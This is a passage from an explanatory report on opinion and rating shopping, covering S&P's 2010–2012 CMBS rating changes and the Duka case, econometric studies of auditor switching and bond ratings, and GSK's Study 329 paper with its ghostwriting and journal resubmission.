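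The most detailed account of how issuers shopped for ratings is the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), an administrative law judge's decision in a case against a manager at the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P). An issuer showed a planned deal privately to several agencies. Each spent about two weeks reviewing a sample of the loans, then told the issuer how large a cushion against losses it would require. The issuer usually hired two agencies and tended to choose those that required the smallest cushions. Ethan Penner, an investor, testified that once S&P or its rival Moody's had rated a deal, the issuer would ask another agency whether it could match that rating and would hire it only if it could.

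An agency that asks for too large a cushion isn't hired and never produces a formal rating, so requiring issuers to publish every rating they buy would not reveal this kind of shopping.

### Lost deals and a looser method at S&P

After the financial crisis, S&P tried to become stricter. It hired Mark Adelson as chief credit officer in 2008, and he later testified that competition for business tempted agencies to loosen their ratings. In June 2009 S&P published criteria for conduit/fusion deals, the most common kind of commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). The criteria set a 19% cushion for the AAA bonds in a typical pool, and many in the market thought them too conservative.

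New CMBS deals returned in 2010, but S&P lost the work of rating some of them. Barbara Duka, who ran the group that rated new CMBS, wrote in an October email that S&P had lost one deal because "our feedback was much more conservative than the other rating agencies". The SEC's enforcement staff quoted this and similar emails in the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) against her. According to the judge's decision, S&P also lost at least seven ratings over four or five months in 2010 because issuers disliked contract terms that made them responsible for the accuracy of the information they supplied. An agency could therefore lose work for protecting itself against bad information as well as for rating strictly. Financial Advisor reports that Wall Street later began dropping Moody's from CMBS deals too, after Moody's demanded more protection for investors.

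In December 2010 Duka's group changed how it estimated defaults. S&P's models compared the income from each property with the yearly payments on its loan. The group had been calculating the payments at fixed rates, such as 8.25% of the loan for an office building, unless the contract required more. When the contract rate was lower than the fixed rate, the group now used the average of the two.

Suppose an office building earns $780,000 a year and has a $10 million loan with contractual payments of 6.5%, or $650,000. At 8.25%, the payments would be $825,000, more than the building earns. At the average of the two rates, 7.375%, they would be $737,500, which the building's earnings would cover. Using the average therefore reduced the number of defaults the model predicted and the size of the cushion it required. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist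 Order* (2018), which ended the case against Duka, found that the change had cut the cushion by between a quarter and a little over half in seven of the eight deals affected.

S&P did not tell investors about the change. Its reports on the eight deals, published between February and July 2011, contained figures calculated by the stricter method. For a Morgan Stanley deal, S&P gave the bank figures based on the average but gave investors figures based on the fixed rates.

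### The withdrawal and what followed

In July 2011 S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with a cushion of only 14.5%, in a $1.5 billion deal arranged by Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. Investors complained, and one called the low cushions "stunning". S&P's senior managers investigated and learned about the averaging. Adelson believed this method broke the published criteria and recommended withdrawing the rating. On 28 July S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings of this deal and another involving Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage company.

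The rating committees for both deals objected in writing, insisting that their ratings had been correct. Less than three weeks later, S&P announced that the averaging method was consistent with its definitions and that it would keep using the method. By then the withdrawal had stopped the Goldman deal from closing on time.

Issuers stopped hiring S&P for conduit/fusion deals. By March 2012, Goldman, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley were all bypassing it, according to The Real Deal's *S&P out of CMBS game* (2012). Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, found that S&P rated no such deals from the withdrawal until September 2012, although it continued to rate other kinds of CMBS.

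S&P lost a whole line of business after it withdrew a doubtful rating in the middle of a sale. Withdrawing the rating was strict, and the banks may have punished S&P for it, but they also had other reasons to avoid the agency. They had reason to fear that S&P would abandon another sale halfway through, whatever its standards. Investors had also just learned that S&P's reports did not describe its actual method, so its ratings may have become less useful for selling bonds. When JPMorgan hired S&P again in October 2012, it hired three other agencies for the same deal, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P.

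The record does not show which of these reasons mattered most, but the answer may make little difference to an agency's incentives. The loss would have been just as large if the banks had cared only about reliability. Managers who find a fault in a rating that is about to be used now have an example of how much an agency can lose by correcting it in public.

### New criteria and a study of the Depression

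In June 2012, S&P proposed new criteria with a target cushion of about 20% for AAA bonds. To support the figure, it released an article that estimated average losses of about 20% on commercial mortgages in the Great Depression, the kind of crisis S&P said AAA bonds should survive.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) against S&P, the early estimates of the senior S&P officer who did the research ranged above 50%. He wrote beside the 20% target that he was "not sure of justification", and his completed analysis put losses at about 29.5%. With a 20% cushion, losses of that size would cost holders of AAA bonds nearly 12% of their money.

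After discussions with the group that rated new deals, he left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve. These included many of the worst losses, and without them his results supported the 20% target. The analysis also covered loans made as far back as 1900, many of which the Depression did not affect, and it used discounted losses, which looked smaller than losses calculated with the industry's usual measure. The article did not adequately explain any of these choices.

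The officer complained repeatedly while the group removed information from his study. He told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch", and worried that he might have to answer to the Department of Justice or the SEC. After publication, he praised his own role in the article, writing that he recognised the need to balance "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution".

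In the final criteria, published in September, S&P also described its standard as stricter than its own tests had shown. It wrote that a typical, well-diversified deal would need a cushion of about 20%. In tests on eight deals with the financial ratios it called typical, the average cushion was 18.8% and the lowest was 14.8%. Six of the eight were not well diversified by S&P's definition, and would have needed less if they had been. An investor who compared only the headline targets would have thought that S&P had become slightly stricter since 2009, when the target was 19%.

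Issuers hired S&P for about 25 deals under the new criteria between October 2012 and June 2014. Baghai and Becker compared its ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same bonds. In their data, which began in 2008, the agencies did not disagree on any conduit/fusion bond before S&P's withdrawal. After S&P returned, its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, and about a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher excluding bonds that every agency had rated AAA. The difference appeared in large deals and in deals from the biggest issuers, where S&P had the most business to gain. They found no such change in other kinds of CMBS.

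A tenth of a notch is small, but published ratings are a poor measure of how far standards differ in this market. In 2010, when S&P asked for a larger cushion than its rivals, the issuer could hire the rivals instead, so the disagreement never appeared in the published ratings. Baghai and Becker caution that higher ratings may not fully explain S&P's recovery, since it could also have changed its fees or contract terms.

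S&P settled with the SEC in January 2015, paying $15 million over the Depression article and the 2012 criteria without admitting or denying the findings. The settlements over its CMBS ratings and other matters came to about $58 million in all, and S&P agreed not to rate conduit/fusion deals for a year.

### One motive, tested at a hearing

When the SEC (2015) announced the settlements, it accused S&P of "loosening its rating criteria to obtain business". Duka refused to settle, so a judge later heard the evidence that the 2010 change of method had this motive. The SEC's staff alleged that she had ordered the change because strict criteria were driving work away from her group and threatening her position.

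After nine days of testimony, the judge found no evidence that Duka had acted for a commercial purpose. Several of her analysts had come to think the fixed rates made no sense. Nearly all the loans had fixed interest, so a recession would not raise the payments, yet the model predicted that every loan in a pool would default. Her group had more work than it could handle, and she was asking for more staff. The judge also found that the head of S&P's criteria for such securities had approved the change, although he denied it. The judge found Duka negligent for failing to make sure investors were told, and fined her $7,500.

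In 2018 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lucia v. SEC*, on how the SEC appointed its judges, entitled Duka to a new hearing. She instead settled for the same $7,500, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's final order again found negligence and made no finding that she had changed the method to win business.

The hearing shows why a settlement should not be treated as proof of motive. A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and when it does, nobody cross-examines the SEC's witnesses. The emails about lost deals looked damning when the staff quoted them alone, but the judge pointed out that reporting lost business, and the reasons for it, was part of Duka's job. The evidence about the Depression article is more direct because it includes notes the officer wrote at the time, but it comes from a settlement and no judge has tested it.

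Even if the judge was right about Duka, commercial pressure may have affected the outcome. One of her analysts conceded that people at S&P believed smaller cushions would bring in more business. An agency's staff can sincerely believe a strict method is wrong and also know that dropping it will please clients. The agency may consider such doubts sooner than doubts about a lenient method. And issuers who hire the agencies that require the smallest cushions will favour lenient methods whether or not anyone at those agencies is thinking about money.

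### Why cases cannot show how common shopping is

The Enron papers became public because the company collapsed and Congress investigated, and S&P's change of method became known because investors complained about one deal. If Enron had survived, Andersen's note about replacing Bass would probably still be in a private file. An auditor who drops an objection before anyone writes it down leaves no evidence.

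Regulators also tend to pursue the cases they think they can prove, so even a complete list of enforcement cases would be an unrepresentative sample of companies and their assessors. The case documents can show how a client removed a critic or how an agency arrived at a convenient number, and sometimes what the people involved were thinking. But they would look much the same whether one company in a hundred shopped for its verdicts or half did. Estimating the share requires data on large numbers of companies that nobody has investigated.

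## Statistical studies of audit opinions and credit ratings

US public companies must file their audit opinions and promptly report any change of auditor, so researchers can study thousands of companies that no regulator has investigated. The early studies that Lennox criticised looked only at companies that had changed auditors, and compared their opinions before and after the change. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) cites four such studies, published between 1982 and 1998, that found no link between changing auditors and getting a better opinion.

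Their own figures, for US companies from 2004 to 2012, show how researchers could reach that conclusion. Among companies that had received a going-concern opinion, about 84% of those that kept their auditor received another the next year, compared with about 82% of those that changed. Changing auditors even seems to hurt companies with a clean opinion, since about 11% of those that changed then received a going-concern opinion, compared with 5% of those that stayed.

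But companies in financial trouble change auditors more often than healthy ones, and any auditor is more likely to give them a warning, so changing auditors may still have improved their chances of avoiding one.

### Two predictions for each company

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated the audit opinions each company could expect if it kept its auditor and if it changed auditors.

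Lennox starts with a statistical model of which companies get bad opinions, using data on companies that changed auditors and companies that did not. The US version accounts for last year's opinion, profits, debts, size, growth and several other measures of a company's condition. It also includes whether the company changed auditors, and allows a change to help some kinds of company and harm others. He then uses the model to make two predictions for every company, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it changes.

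Suppose a hypothetical toy maker is losing money and received a going-concern opinion last year. The model predicts a 70% chance of another bad opinion if the company keeps its auditor and 45% if it changes. If the toy maker dismisses its auditor, the method classifies the dismissal as opinion shopping. A healthy rival might have a 5% chance of a bad opinion if it stays and 7% if it changes, so it does better by staying.

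The toy maker may have changed auditors for a lower fee. Lennox therefore tests across all companies whether those with a larger predicted gain dismiss their auditors more often, after allowing for financial health, size and growth. If they do, companies seem to be taking the likely opinion into account.

Using UK data from 1988 to 1994, he found that companies would have received bad opinions more often if each had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. When he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, as the earlier US studies did, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

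The US results might have differed because US companies had to disclose recent disagreements with a departing auditor, while UK companies did not even have to tell the London Stock Exchange about a change. Lennox therefore repeated the test on US companies from 1996 to 1998, with 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. He again found that companies kept or dismissed auditors as if they were shopping for favourable opinions.

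The toy maker's figures are close to his estimates. In a simple version of his US model, a company with a 70% chance of a second bad opinion would cut that chance to about 44% by changing auditors, while a company with a 5% chance of a first bad opinion would raise it to about 7%. He estimated that a predicted gain of 25 percentage points from changing auditors raises a typical company's chance of dismissing its auditor from about 4% to about 10%. Most companies that could expect a better opinion from another auditor therefore kept the one they had.

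Lennox classed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping. Changing auditors cut these companies' chance of a bad opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. For the other 686, it raised the chance by nearly 2 points. Across all 828, the chance fell by an average of less than 2 points, which explains why studies that looked only at the average found no effect.

The 17% includes every dismissal that the model predicted would improve the opinion, whatever the company's reason, so some of these companies may only have wanted a lower fee. It leaves out companies that shopped based on information that wasn't in the model, and those whose auditors gave in to pressure without being replaced.

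Lennox did find independent support for the classification. US companies disclose whether their audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, approved or recommended a change of auditor. Committees approved 38% of the dismissals that he classed as shopping and 65% of the others. They met about as often in the shopping cases as in the rest, which suggests that the missing approvals weren't just a sign of inactive committees. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved of shopping. These directors had much more information about the dismissals than the model used, and they seem to have objected to many of the dismissals it classed as shopping.

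### Opinions on internal controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced auditors' opinions on internal controls for many US companies, and Newton and colleagues used Lennox's method to study these opinions. They had reason to expect companies to shop for them, because a company gains more by avoiding a bad opinion on its controls than by avoiding a warning that it may fail. Investors can often see from the accounts that a company is close to failure, but they can rarely learn about weak controls except from the auditor's opinion.

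Their main test covered 11,361 company-years between 2005 and 2011 (one company observed for three years counts as three). Every company began the year with an auditor from the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, and in 322 cases the company dismissed that auditor. Companies would have received more adverse opinions on their controls if they had made the opposite choice, keeping an auditor they dismissed or dismissing one they kept. The evidence was weaker for companies that switched between Big Four firms, which suggests that much of the shopping involved smaller auditors.

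The researchers also compared cities by how closely accounting firms competed. They treated a small difference in market share between a company's auditor and its nearest local rival as one sign of strong competition. In the more competitive markets, they found shopping on every measure. In the less competitive ones, they found it when they used the model's raw scores but not when they converted the scores into probabilities.

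This is evidence against the common assumption that more competition makes audits better, but it isn't decisive. In a city where several firms compete closely, a dissatisfied company can also get more second opinions, including well-informed ones. The study shows that companies use the choice when they have it, but gives weaker evidence on whether the firms they choose are lenient.

The timing of dismissals suggests a less innocent motive. Newton and colleagues found much stronger evidence of shopping among the 85 dismissals in the second half of the financial year, when a company can better predict its auditor's opinion, than among the 237 earlier ones. More than half of the late switchers went to an auditor outside the Big Four, compared with a third of the early ones. In Lennox's US data, too, dismissals that looked like shopping tended to come late.

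They also looked at 1,124 company-years in which the accounts later proved wrong although nobody had reported a material weakness at the time. They found evidence of shopping in this group too. Shopping may therefore have kept some real weaknesses hidden, although an auditor can also miss a weakness through ordinary error. Shopping probably does not explain why companies reported fewer weaknesses over time, because the researchers found about as much of it in 2005–2007 as in 2008–2011.

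When they applied the same test to going-concern opinions, they found shopping before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not after it. However, their sample consisted mostly of large, profitable companies, which seldom have a going-concern warning to avoid. Fewer than 1% of the companies in the sample received one.

### Troubled companies and missed bankruptcies

Companies that are losing money have more reason to shop for audit opinions. Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, studied US companies that had reported a loss or spent more cash on their operations than they brought in. Their data covered 2004 to 2012, according to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*. They found that these companies succeeded in avoiding going-concern opinions. A later study of distressed companies,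 *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (2024), reached the same conclusion for 2004 to 2015 and found more shopping among companies that moved to auditors outside the Big Four.

The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) estimates that 57% of the companies shopped for opinions, but this striking number is the least reliable in the study. The study counted a company as a shopper if it made the choice, staying or switching, that the model linked to a lower chance of a warning. Many companies would make that choice without thinking about the opinion. Suppose that staying is the better choice for 600 of 1,000 companies and switching is better for the other 400. If every company has a 90% chance of keeping its auditor out of habit, about 540 of the first group and 40 of the second will make the better choice. The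 method would class 58% of the 1,000 companies as shoppers, although none of them shopped.

Only 16% of the supposed shoppers received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. This gap is unsurprising for a similar reason, since the study defined shoppers as the companies that had taken the option with the lower predicted chance of a warning.

The companies' later outcomes are better evidence. Among the 142 that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the other companies. The definition may also have produced some of this difference. But it applied equally to shoppers that changed auditors and shoppers that stayed, and Chung and colleagues found the excess of clean opinions before bankruptcy only among those that changed. Shoppers that changed auditors also had to correct their published accounts more often than companies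 that had not shopped, while those that stayed did not.

The researchers think this is because a new auditor has start-up costs to recover and so is more afraid of losing the client, much as Magee and Tseng's model predicts for a firm that has bid low. They also found that the audit firms that took on the most clients that had switched auditors to shop for opinions did poorer audits for their other clients. These firms were usually outside the Big Four and had less reputation to lose.

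Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that UK managers changed auditors to avoid bad reports, but also that these changes made reports less accurate because the new auditors knew less about the company. A new auditor's failure to warn of a bankruptcy could therefore be an honest mistake.

The 2014 paper by Choi and colleagues, an earlier version of the same research, helps separate these explanations because it compares the shoppers with companies that changed auditors for other reasons, so both groups had new auditors. The shoppers still had to correct their accounts more often, and their reported profits depended more on adjustments that managers can influence. They also paid their new auditors more, which could reflect either payment for leniency or a higher charge for a riskier client.

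### Changes in accounting estimates

A company can shop for an auditor who will accept a particular accounting treatment, whatever the final opinion says. Accounts depend on many estimates, such as how long a machine will last. If a company spreads the cost of a $10 million machine over eight years instead of five, the yearly charge falls from $2 million to $1.25 million and reported profit rises by $750,000. The eight-year estimate may be right, but it is hard for an auditor to check.

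DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, collected changes of this kind from the filings of 1,528 US companies that had changed auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015. Companies must disclose exactly how such a change affects their profits, so the researchers did not have to estimate the effect. In the three years before a switch, companies made a discretionary change that raised profits in 2% of years, compared with about 4.5% in the three years after. Changes forced on companies from outside, for instance by a tax inspection or the end of a lawsuit, did not become more common. If the companies had merely been going through a turbulent time, both kinds should have increased.

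Companies that raised their profits in this way after a switch were more likely to have to correct them downwards later. They also received fewer going-concern opinions, and their shares did worse. These changes were more common when the company had switched in the last quarter of its financial year or had reported a disagreement with its old auditor.

This is some of the strongest evidence that companies find auditors who allow what their previous auditors would not. But it concerns a small part of the accounts, and DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors had knowingly accepted the changes or had been fooled.

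### Offices and partners of the same firm

A company can also move its audit to another office of the same accounting firm. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, applied Lennox's method to such moves in the US from 2000 to 2017. Companies again avoided going-concern opinions by switching, which is opinion shopping by the method's usual standard.

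But the companies that succeeded were mostly at low risk of bankruptcy. They tended to choose offices that seldom gave warnings to companies that then survived, and they afterwards reported higher-quality earnings than companies whose attempts failed. Chen, Francis and Hou conclude that these companies were looking for auditors who understood them better, as in Dye's model of information-driven changes. An earlier version of the research, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found a stronger effect for moves involving larger offices or offices that specialised in the client's industry, which also fits this explanation.

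An office that gives few mistaken warnings may give few warnings of any kind, so that part of the evidence is ambiguous. The low risk of bankruptcy and the better earnings are harder to reconcile with leniency. The result may not apply to moves between firms, since offices of the same firm share methods and a reputation, and a client has less to gain by playing one off against another. Still, the result shows that Lennox's test can give the same answer for a company that escapes an honest auditor and one that escapes a mistaken one. Only later bankruptcies, corrections and earnings can help distinguish the two cases.

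Clients may also influence which partner inside a firm handles their audit, as Enron did with Carl Bass. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues found that companies in China, where the partner's name is disclosed, obtained better opinions by changing partners. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found no such effect in Spain, although Spanish companies did shop by changing firms. Clients' influence inside accounting firms seems to vary by country.

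### The opinion nobody saw

All the studies that use Lennox's method rely on predicting the opinion a company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. No one can check this prediction, and it will be wrong if companies that change auditors differ from the others in some way that the data do not record.

Suppose 1,000 companies received a warning last year, and half have since found a new investor. The investor makes each company safer but does not yet appear in its accounts. New investors also like to bring in an auditor they know. All the auditors in this example are equally strict.

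| | New investor | No new investor | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of another warning, from any auditor | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Change auditors | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Change and get a warning | 40 | 16 | 56 (47% of those that change) |
| Stay and get a warning | 160 | 384 | 544 (62% of those that stay) |

A researcher with no data on the investors will conclude that changing auditors cuts the chance of a warning from 62% to 47%. The model will then predict a gain from changing for every company that had a warning last year. Because those companies also change auditors more often than companies with clean opinions, the predicted gain will appear to explain their choice, and the researcher will report successful opinion shopping where there was none.

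Hidden information can also conceal shopping. If managers learn that a bank is about to refuse them a loan and change auditors before their current auditor finds out, the companies that change will be in worse shape than they look. They will therefore get more warnings than the model predicts, which will make changing auditors seem less useful than it was.

Repeating the test in more countries does not remove this problem, because every repetition relies on the same kind of prediction. Evidence that does not depend on the predictions, such as the audit committee objections in Lennox's US data and the changes in estimates that DeFond and colleagues collected, is more useful. Together with the missed bankruptcies, this evidence makes it likely that some US companies shop successfully for lenient auditors, but none of the studies gives a dependable figure for how many.

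### Ratings of corporate bonds

Researchers who study credit ratings have an advantage because several agencies often rate the same company. If one agency did not rate a new bond, its ratings of the company's other bonds give a good idea of how it would have rated the new one.

Kronlund used this in the study of corporate bonds mentioned earlier. Suppose Moody's usually rates a company's bonds one notch higher than S&P does. If the company is shopping, it should be more likely to get its next bond rated by Moody's. Kronlund estimated how each agency's ratings of a company typically differed from the other agencies' ratings, and found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that rated the company most favourably. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until they had sold the bond.

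Issuers shopped more for ratings on complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts. Bonds with upwardly biased ratings were later more likely to default or lose their rating, which makes it less likely that issuers had simply chosen the agencies that understood them best. Investors demanded higher yields on these bonds, which made up for some of the bias, but an insurer whose reserves depend on the official rating can still hold too little capital against them.

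### Shopping, catering and bad models before the financial crisis

In 2007 and 2008 the rating agencies downgraded large numbers of structured securities, which are bonds paid from pools of mortgages or other debts. Many had been rated AAA. Researchers disagree about how much of this failure came from rating shopping and how much from models that were wrong.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) compared securities by how many agencies had rated them. An issuer that publishes a single rating may be hiding lower ones, so if issuers shop for ratings, securities with one rating should perform worse. These securities were more likely to have lost their original rating by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. But over 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping could not account for most of the collapse even if it had caused every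 downgrade among the rest.

A mistaken model could have done so without any shopping. An AAA bond might be backed by 100 equal loans that pay nothing if they default, and lose money only if more than 12 of them do. If each loan has a 5% chance of default, independently of the others, the bond has about a 0.15% chance of a loss. If the true chance of default is 10%, the bond's risk rises to about 20%, more than a hundred times as high. If borrowers tend to default together, as they do when house prices fall everywhere, the risk is higher still. Agencies that relied on similar assumptions would all have rated the bond AAA, so an investor who insisted on three ratings would have gained very little protection.

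Commercial pressure may still affect bonds with several ratings, though. Agencies competing for the same issuers may all loosen their standards, and the issuer can then publish every rating it receives. Griffin and colleagues looked for this kind of catering in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They found that AAA bonds from CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. If the agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely picked the best ratings, the bonds with two ratings should have been safer.

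They also found that an agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. A faulty model alone does not explain this, because the agency was overriding its model to move closer to its rival. Bonds with these adjustments were downgraded more later. Their prices had not reflected the adjustments, so the buyers of CDOs seem to have been less alert than the bond investors in Kronlund's study.

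The two studies seem to conflict over whether a second rating was a good sign or a bad one, perhaps partly because Benmelech and Dlugosz measured early downgrades and Griffin and colleagues measured defaults. Defaults are the better measure of whether a rating was wrong, because an agency decides when to downgrade a bond and may be slow to admit a mistake.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, also tested for catering, by asking whether agencies favoured their best customers. They combined the ratings of all the bonds in each deal, because an agency can favour an issuer by letting it sell more of the deal as AAA without changing any one bond's rating. After controlling for risk and for differences between issuers, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The advantage was larger for very complex deals and for deals sold during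 the credit boom, which agrees with the models of Skreta and Veldkamp and of Bolton and colleagues. Shared bad assumptions alone should not have made an issuer's ratings depend on how much it paid the agencies.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since an issuer will bring more deals to an agency that sincerely rates them well. In that case the issuer is shopping among honest agencies. Either way, the agencies that rate an issuer's deals most favourably get more of its business.

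In *Exploring Rating Shopping for European Triple A Senior Structured Finance Securities*, Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink (2017) found no evidence of shopping. This is a reason not to assume that issuers shopped in every market. It is weaker evidence about structured securities in general, because agencies have little room to disagree publicly about the AAA bonds at the top of a deal. As with S&P's commercial mortgage deals, issuers may have dropped the strictest agencies before any agency published a rating.

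Bad models probably explain why so many ratings failed at once, and the studies of CDOs and of issuers' business suggest that commercial pressure made many of the ratings worse. The two causes are hard to separate fully, because an agency that is losing deals has less reason to look for errors in a model that produces the ratings its clients want.

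## Cases on record: drug companies, journals and ethics boards

A drug company often comes close to writing the assessment of its own drug, which a company can't do with its audit report even if it replaces its auditor. The drug company may own the trial data, pay for the first draft of the paper and help to choose the journal. Editors and reviewers then judge only what is in the paper. The best records of how drug companies have used this control come from lawsuits that forced them to hand over contracts, emails and drafts.

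### The results of Study 329

In the mid-1990s SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, funded a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat) in 275 adolescents with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older antidepressant. The Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (JAACAP) published the results in July 2001 in a paper that called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective".

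Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, compared the paper with internal company documents. Jureidini first saw these as a reviewer for a law firm that was suing GSK, but the documents the article relies on are public. The trial's plan named two primary outcomes, the main tests of whether the drug worked, and six secondary ones. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on any of the eight. The published trial paper left out four of these outcomes and added four new ones.

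| Outcome in the published paper | In the original plan? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 8 or less on the Hamilton depression scale ("remission") | No | 0.02 |
| Score of 8 or less, or at least halved ("response") | Yes, primary | 0.11 |
| Depressed mood, one item on the Hamilton scale | No | 0.001 |
| Depressed mood, one item in a diagnostic interview | No | 0.05 |
| Rated "much" or "very much" improved | No | 0.02 |
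| Depression scale of the same interview | Yes, secondary | 0.07 |
| Average rating of improvement | Yes, secondary | 0.09 |
| Change in total Hamilton score | Yes, primary | 0.13 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so the four new outcomes were the only significant ones. The paper said its outcomes had been chosen in advance, but no known document mentions the interview's mood item until at least eight months after the researchers learned who had received which treatment.

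Jureidini and colleagues count at least 27 outcomes that the company tested, of which these four were positive. If a drug does nothing, 27 independent tests will produce at least one significant result in its favour about half the time. The tests in Study 329 overlapped, so the four positive results may all reflect the same real effect or the same fluke. The strongest result would narrowly remain significant after a strict correction for 27 tests, but not if its p-value were 0.003, the figure from a GSK website that Healy (2026) quotes in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable*.

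The paper's second author, Neal Ryan, later testified that the study had shown only a "signal" that other trials needed to confirm. Murgatroyd (2025) quotes this testimony in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. Murgatroyd, a lawyer, represented families whose children had killed or injured themselves after taking paroxetine, and later sued the journal's owner. According to the complaint, two further company trials in young people had failed before the paper appeared.

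The paper also played down harm. The company's final report recorded serious adverse events in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of the 87 on the placebo. It classed suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability". Jureidini and colleagues reviewed its case descriptions and found at least eight patients on paroxetine who had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal ideas, compared with one on the placebo. A draft by James McCafferty, a company scientist, had listed worsening depression, emotional lability and hostility among the events possibly related to treatment, but the published paper said that the treating doctors considered only one event, a headache, to be related to paroxetine.

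### From one journal to the next

The company and the authors first sent the paper to JAMA, a leading general medical journal, which rejected it in October 1999. One reviewer noticed that the definitions of "remission" and "response" overlapped. A patient whose Hamilton score fell from 24 to 12 had responded but was not in remission. The difference mattered because paroxetine had a significant effect on remission, which was not a planned outcome, but not on response, which was a primary outcome.

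The version prepared for JAACAP made this harder to see. It dropped remission from the list of outcomes but kept the remission figures, placing them where a reader would expect the response figures. In July 2000 a JAACAP reviewer asked the authors to state the primary outcomes. They named them but did not say that paroxetine had failed on both. The final text falsely said that the drug had beaten the placebo on "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)", although the main table gave the correct numbers.

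Study 329 is a case of journal shopping because a reviewer had pointed to a flaw and the next version of the paper obscured it. Sending the paper to a second journal was not suspicious in itself. JAMA rejects most of the papers it receives, and JAACAP, a child psychiatry journal, was a natural place for this one. Authors may also resubmit a paper because the first reviewers misunderstood it, or after improving it in response to criticism. The documents do not show that anyone chose JAACAP for its leniency.

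In 2003 the paroxetine researchers told critics that they believed the drug worked and that its failures were misleading because they had picked a poor scale. Jureidini and colleagues accept that a sincere belief could have led the researchers to search for better outcomes, but point out that it does not explain why the descriptions of serious adverse events changed, or why flaws remained after reviewers had found them.

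### Ghostwriting and publication planning

Ghostwriting means that someone other than the named authors writes a paper. It is often part of publication planning, in which a company decides which results to publish, when, in which journals and under whose names. The company then chooses the journal as part of a marketing plan, and may do so before the named authors see a draft.

A company position paper from 1998 set out such a plan for Study 329. *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) reports that its stated target was to manage the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The company planned to present the positive data at a conference in Paris and prepare a full paper. It hired an agency, Scientific Therapeutics Information, which offered to write the paper and coordinate with the authors and the journal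 for $17,250. Under the contract, only the company would review the first draft. The authors as a group would not see the paper until the fourth draft, although some of them commented earlier.

The agency's writer, Sally Laden, worked from a summary of the company's report, which ran to more than 1,400 pages. The lead author, Martin Keller of Brown University, testified that the first draft came from his ideas and that Laden had typed what they discussed. Laden testified that she wrote the draft alone and had not spoken to him beforehand. The draft's title page described it as prepared by Laden for McCafferty. The copies sent to journals omitted that wording, and the published paper credited her with "editorial assistance".

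McHenry and Jureidini found few substantial differences between the first draft and the published paper, and no recognisable contribution from at least ten of its 22 authors. The authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten. According to Murgatroyd, Ryan testified that none of the psychiatrists had seen the raw data, though they had all certified that they had access to it. The company could therefore influence the named authors as it influenced the journal, by limiting what they saw.

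Company staff disagreed about how to present the results. Laden's first draft described eight outcomes as primary, and a company statistician objected that this was misleading. The next drafts called them "depression-related" instead. McCafferty, who complained that the first draft played down the serious adverse events, added a paragraph about them. Someone toned down that paragraph shortly before publication. McHenry and Jureidini think this change came from inside the company but could not establish who made it.

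The company's public relations firm had planned a media campaign for the paper but dropped it after seeing the results. A firm employee wrote that the study had not really shown that the drug worked, which was "not something we want to publicize". The company still sent the paper to its sales representatives in August 2001, with a memo praising the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

McHenry and Jureidini, cited by Murgatroyd, counted 153 articles published by 2008 that discussed whether paroxetine worked in Study 329. Of these, 68 repeated false claims that it did. A reader looking for confirmation in other journals could easily have found several papers that all depended on the first one.

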